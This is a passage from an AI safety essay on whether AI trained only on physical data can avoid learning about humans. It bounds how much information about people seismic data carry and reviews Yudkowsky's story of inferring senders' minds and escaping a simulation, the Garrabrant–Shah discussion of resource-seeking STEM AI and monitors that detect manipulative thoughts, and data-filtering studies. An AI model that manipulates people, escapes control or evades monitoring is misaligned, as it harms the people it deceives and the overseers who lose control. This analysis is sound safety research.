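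Dalrymple's second example is a simulator of Newtonian physics with slightly flexible objects of random shapes. He considered it riskier than Go but more useful for engineering. The simulations engineers use are less random. In *RealPDEBench*, Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated water flowing past cylinders and foils (wing-like shapes), and a flame in a burner supplied with ammonia, methane and air. They chose these cases partly for their relevance to bridges, offshore platforms and aircraft engines. A reader who knew nothing of people could guess from the foils that someone builds things that move through fluids.

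A raw seismogram clearly contains information about people. A species with a nine-day working cycle would leave a peak at nine days instead of seven, and its machines would run at different speeds. People also caused the rise in carbon dioxide measurements since industry began. Intelligent octopuses might burn fossil fuels too, so a rise alone would be weak evidence of who caused it, but they would be unlikely to produce the same curve.

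No selection of real measurements can be completely free of information about people. Light that left a distant galaxy before humans existed contains no human emissions, but people still chose which galaxy to observe, when, and at what wavelengths. The light's spectrum also depends on the actual laws of physics.

### How much a faint trace can carry

Since real measurements fail, it helps to know by how much. Suppose each reading Y is the sum of a natural part N and a human part H. Assume that both follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), that they are independent of each other, and that every sample is independent of the rest. The information that a reading carries about its human part is then

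I(H;Y) = ½ log₂(1 + σ_H² / σ_N²)

where σ_H² and σ_N² are the variances of the human and natural parts. If the human variance is a hundredth of the natural variance, or 20 dB lower, the result is half the base-2 logarithm of 1.01, about 0.007 bits per sample. A million samples carry about 7,000 bits, or 900 bytes, roughly the size of a long paragraph of plain text. A seismometer that takes 100 samples a second records a million in under three hours.

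No human signal of the same strength could carry more information than a natural background of this kind, and many would carry much less because they are repetitive. The hum of a steady pump, for example, has a frequency, a strength and a phase, and once a system has estimated those, further samples add almost no information.

In real recordings the ceiling can be much higher, because natural and human vibrations often have different frequencies. Suppose that 99.9% of the natural power is in the lower half of the recorded frequencies and all the human power is in the upper half. The human part still has a hundredth of the natural variance overall, but in the upper half it is ten times as strong as the background. Applying the formula to each half separately gives an average of about 0.86 bits per sample, which raises the ceiling 120-fold. This example is closer to conditions in a city.

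Cleaning lowers the limit on how much information about people the data can contain, but collecting more data raises it. In the simple case, removing another 99% of the human signal's power would lower the limit to about 72 bits per million samples. A hundred million samples, which take less than 12 days to record, would bring the total limit back to about 7,000 bits.

These are bits about H, the vibration that people cause. Let Z be a fact about human psychology, such as how easily people notice a lie. Information about Z can reach the recording only through the vibration, so

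I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;H)

If traffic would be the same whether people were easy or hard to fool, I(Z;H) is zero, and even a billion samples would carry no information about how easily people are fooled. Traffic does depend on some mental states, such as fear of infection during the pandemic, so the data probably contain at least a little information about psychology. But nearly all of the 7,000 bits would describe things like when a lorry passed and how heavy it was.

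### From traffic to minds

The best argument that even a faint leak is dangerous is that a very intelligent system might learn far more from it than people would expect. Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. The stars begin to flicker, sending humanity one bit a second, with about 4.2 million bits to a picture. From a few pictures, people work out much of the physics of the senders' universe. Over about half a billion years and many more pictures, they infer the senders' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access and escape from what turns out to be a simulation.

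Yudkowsky claimed that any bit with even a tiny correlation to a fact provides some information about it. Each bit can at best halve the remaining possibilities, but 7,000 useful bits could in principle single out one possibility among 2⁷⁰⁰⁰. He also accepted that a bit with exactly zero correlation to a fact provides no information about it, so Dalrymple's condition would work if met, but a small failure to meet it might matter.

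The story is a thought experiment, and its characters have better data than a seismogram. Some of the later pictures show the senders making signs to teach the viewers a word, which reveals something about how the senders think and communicate. A seismogram records vibrations from trains and pumps, which are not meant to communicate anything.

In *could a superintelligence deduce* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied to Yudkowsky's further claim that a superintelligence might think of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. titotal argues that observations must suit the question. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, several billion times as much. More video might not help, because the apples could also change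 the airflow in a way that pushes them together. Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and shield it from the wind to measure the attraction between masses.

A system that learns about people from traffic vibrations has a similar problem. People might drive more because they have more money, feel safer or have lost their local shop, and the ground could vibrate in the same way in each case. More recordings cannot distinguish between explanations that predict the same vibrations. The system would need other observations or experiments, such as asking people questions.

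Manipulating someone also requires a way to reach them and some idea of how they will react. A system that knew only that a technological species existed would still have to learn a language, or find another way to influence its users. A system trained only on passive recordings is therefore unlikely to deceive anyone, at least while it cannot learn from people's reactions. However, titotal cautions that a real advanced AI would have far more information than a few frames of video.

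The protection would also weaken if the system became much more capable and began to pursue its own goals. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the transcript of a February 2021 discussion between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, then an AI safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah expected STEM AI to be safer than a system trained with human oversight if both were only somewhat smarter than people, but he was more worried about STEM AI at much higher levels of intelligence. It might seek resources, find that people controlled them, and quickly learn about people. Knowing from its training data that people exist could give such a system a reason to look for more information about them.

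### Does the task or the feedback matter more?

Garrabrant and Shah also discussed where a system's model of humans would come from. Shah initially thought it depended mainly on what developers wanted the system to do, and much less on who provided feedback during training. Learning about people would be of little use to a system that solves physics problems, even if people had helped to train it.

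Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. A developer can score only the result, such as whether an equation is correct, or can also judge how the system reached it. Judging the process gives the system many more examples of what people consider good reasoning. Shah agreed, and later said he had not appreciated this point before the discussion.

Models trained on the same physical measurements could learn different amounts about people, depending on their task and how they are scored. Suppose two models learn from the same seismic recordings. One predicts the next minute of ground motion, so it makes smaller errors if it learns when rush hour begins. The other finds earthquakes, so it only needs to recognise traffic well enough to ignore it. If a computer scores both against the recordings or a list of simulated earthquakes, the scoring adds little information about people,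 but if engineers also grade the models' explanations, their judgement becomes part of the training.

Garrabrant had suggested checking whether a model shared mutual information with humans. Donald Hobson, an audience member, objected that this was "too low a bar". Garrabrant replied that he had not meant mutual information as the test for human modelling, and that the right concept might not exist yet. Hobson proposed counting only the information left after accounting for physics and other background facts. Even this test would flag a model that predicts Monday's traffic, because the working week does not follow from the laws of physics.

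By then Garrabrant wanted to avoid human models mainly because doing so would make a system easier to supervise. He expected it to be easier for transparency tools to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people than to distinguish helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Human traces complicate this, because a good model of ground motion in a city may need to represent weekday traffic. A monitor that banned everything connected with people would reject that model, while allowing traffic would require a rule for what other knowledge of human behaviour is harmless.

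Shah and Garrabrant still disagreed about the overall plan. Shah roughly judged that an approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to lead to a good outcome in practice as one based on AI without human models. Garrabrant wanted researchers to explore both because their risks were different and few people were working on AI without human models. One risk of AI without human models is that a system that has to discover how to reason without human guidance may do so in ways that people find hard to understand.

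### What cleaner data costs

Developers who want less human information in physical data have three main options.

| Data | Human information that remains | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | Choice of equations, shapes and settings | Larger errors on real systems |
| Old or remote measurements | Traces that vary with age, place and substance, plus the choice of what to measure | Few records, with little about the Earth today |
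| Cleaned measurements | Faint residue and the pattern of gaps | Lost data and damage to natural signals |

Simulations give developers the most control. A simulation contains no more information, in the usual mathematical sense, than its program and inputs, but Finzi and colleagues argue that a learner with limited computing power can still learn from it. In the Game of Life, for example, a few simple rules for switching squares on and off produce shapes that travel across the grid. A learner that cannot calculate every step can predict a lot by learning how these shapes move.

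Finzi and colleagues call the amount of structure such a learner can extract "epiplexity". A rough estimate is the area between a model's error curve during training and the curve's final level. This measures how much a model has learned but not what it has learned about, so it could not show whether the model had learned about people. Epiplexity does help explain how a simulation can teach a system a great deal without revealing more about the simulation's makers than its program contains.

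Hu and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when they are trained on simulations instead of real data. They recorded real water flows and flames, simulated the same conditions, and trained several models on each kind of data. When tested on real recordings, models trained on real data had relative errors 9% to 79% lower than models trained on simulations. For flow past a cylinder, the average relative error was 0.24 after training on simulations and 0.11 after training on real data. Training on simulations first and then on real data reduced it to 0.10.

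The real recordings came from the same kind of laboratory equipment as the test recordings, which probably helped the models that trained on them. Even so, programmers leave some real effects out of simulations, and a model can't learn those effects from simulated data. The combined approach reduces this problem but brings back human traces from the equipment. The experiment also doesn't show how few real measurements would be enough, because the combined approach used as many real measurements as training on real data alone did.

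Old and remote measurements record real physics with fewer human emissions, but they are scarce. Neither Greenland ice old enough to be free of human lead nor the Apollo 17 recordings from the Moon could replace modern measurements for forecasting weather or detecting earthquakes.

The language model Talkie shows how hard it is to exclude information by date. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) reports that its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. Information about some later events still got into the model, according to Freiberger in *Talkie Is a Vintage LLM AI Time Machine*. Freiberger also reports that errors in scanned text cut performance to about 30% of what clean text allowed. Talkie's training data are full of information about people, so the model is relevant here only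 as a test of a cutoff date. Physical archives can have similar problems, for example when modern carbon contaminates an old sample.

Cleaning keeps the data recent, and experiments with text suggest that removing a subject can work well. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep language models from learning medicine. They removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which did less damage to other abilities. They estimated that their largest models would need 7,000 times as much computing to perform as well on medical text as they would without filtering. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and it still worked despite some labelling mistakes if the models had enough training.

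*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a similar effort to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Its software first finds documents containing words from a list, then uses other filters to decide which to remove. *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that such filtering can remain effective even when someone deliberately retrains the model on the missing subject. It also tests using the excluded text during training to make the subject harder to learn later.

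These results do not transfer easily to measurements. A developer can delete a sentence about medicine and keep the next one about geology, but a single sample in a seismogram can combine vibrations from a lorry and an ocean wave, so deleting it loses both. Subtracting the lorry's vibration requires a good estimate of it, and any error either leaves some of that vibration in the data or removes part of the wave's signal.

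Filtering explanations of human psychology out of text removes a subject that a model would otherwise learn directly. Earthquake recordings contain no such explanations, so cleaning them more thoroughly would mostly reduce what a system could learn about traffic and machines, and could damage the earthquake signals.
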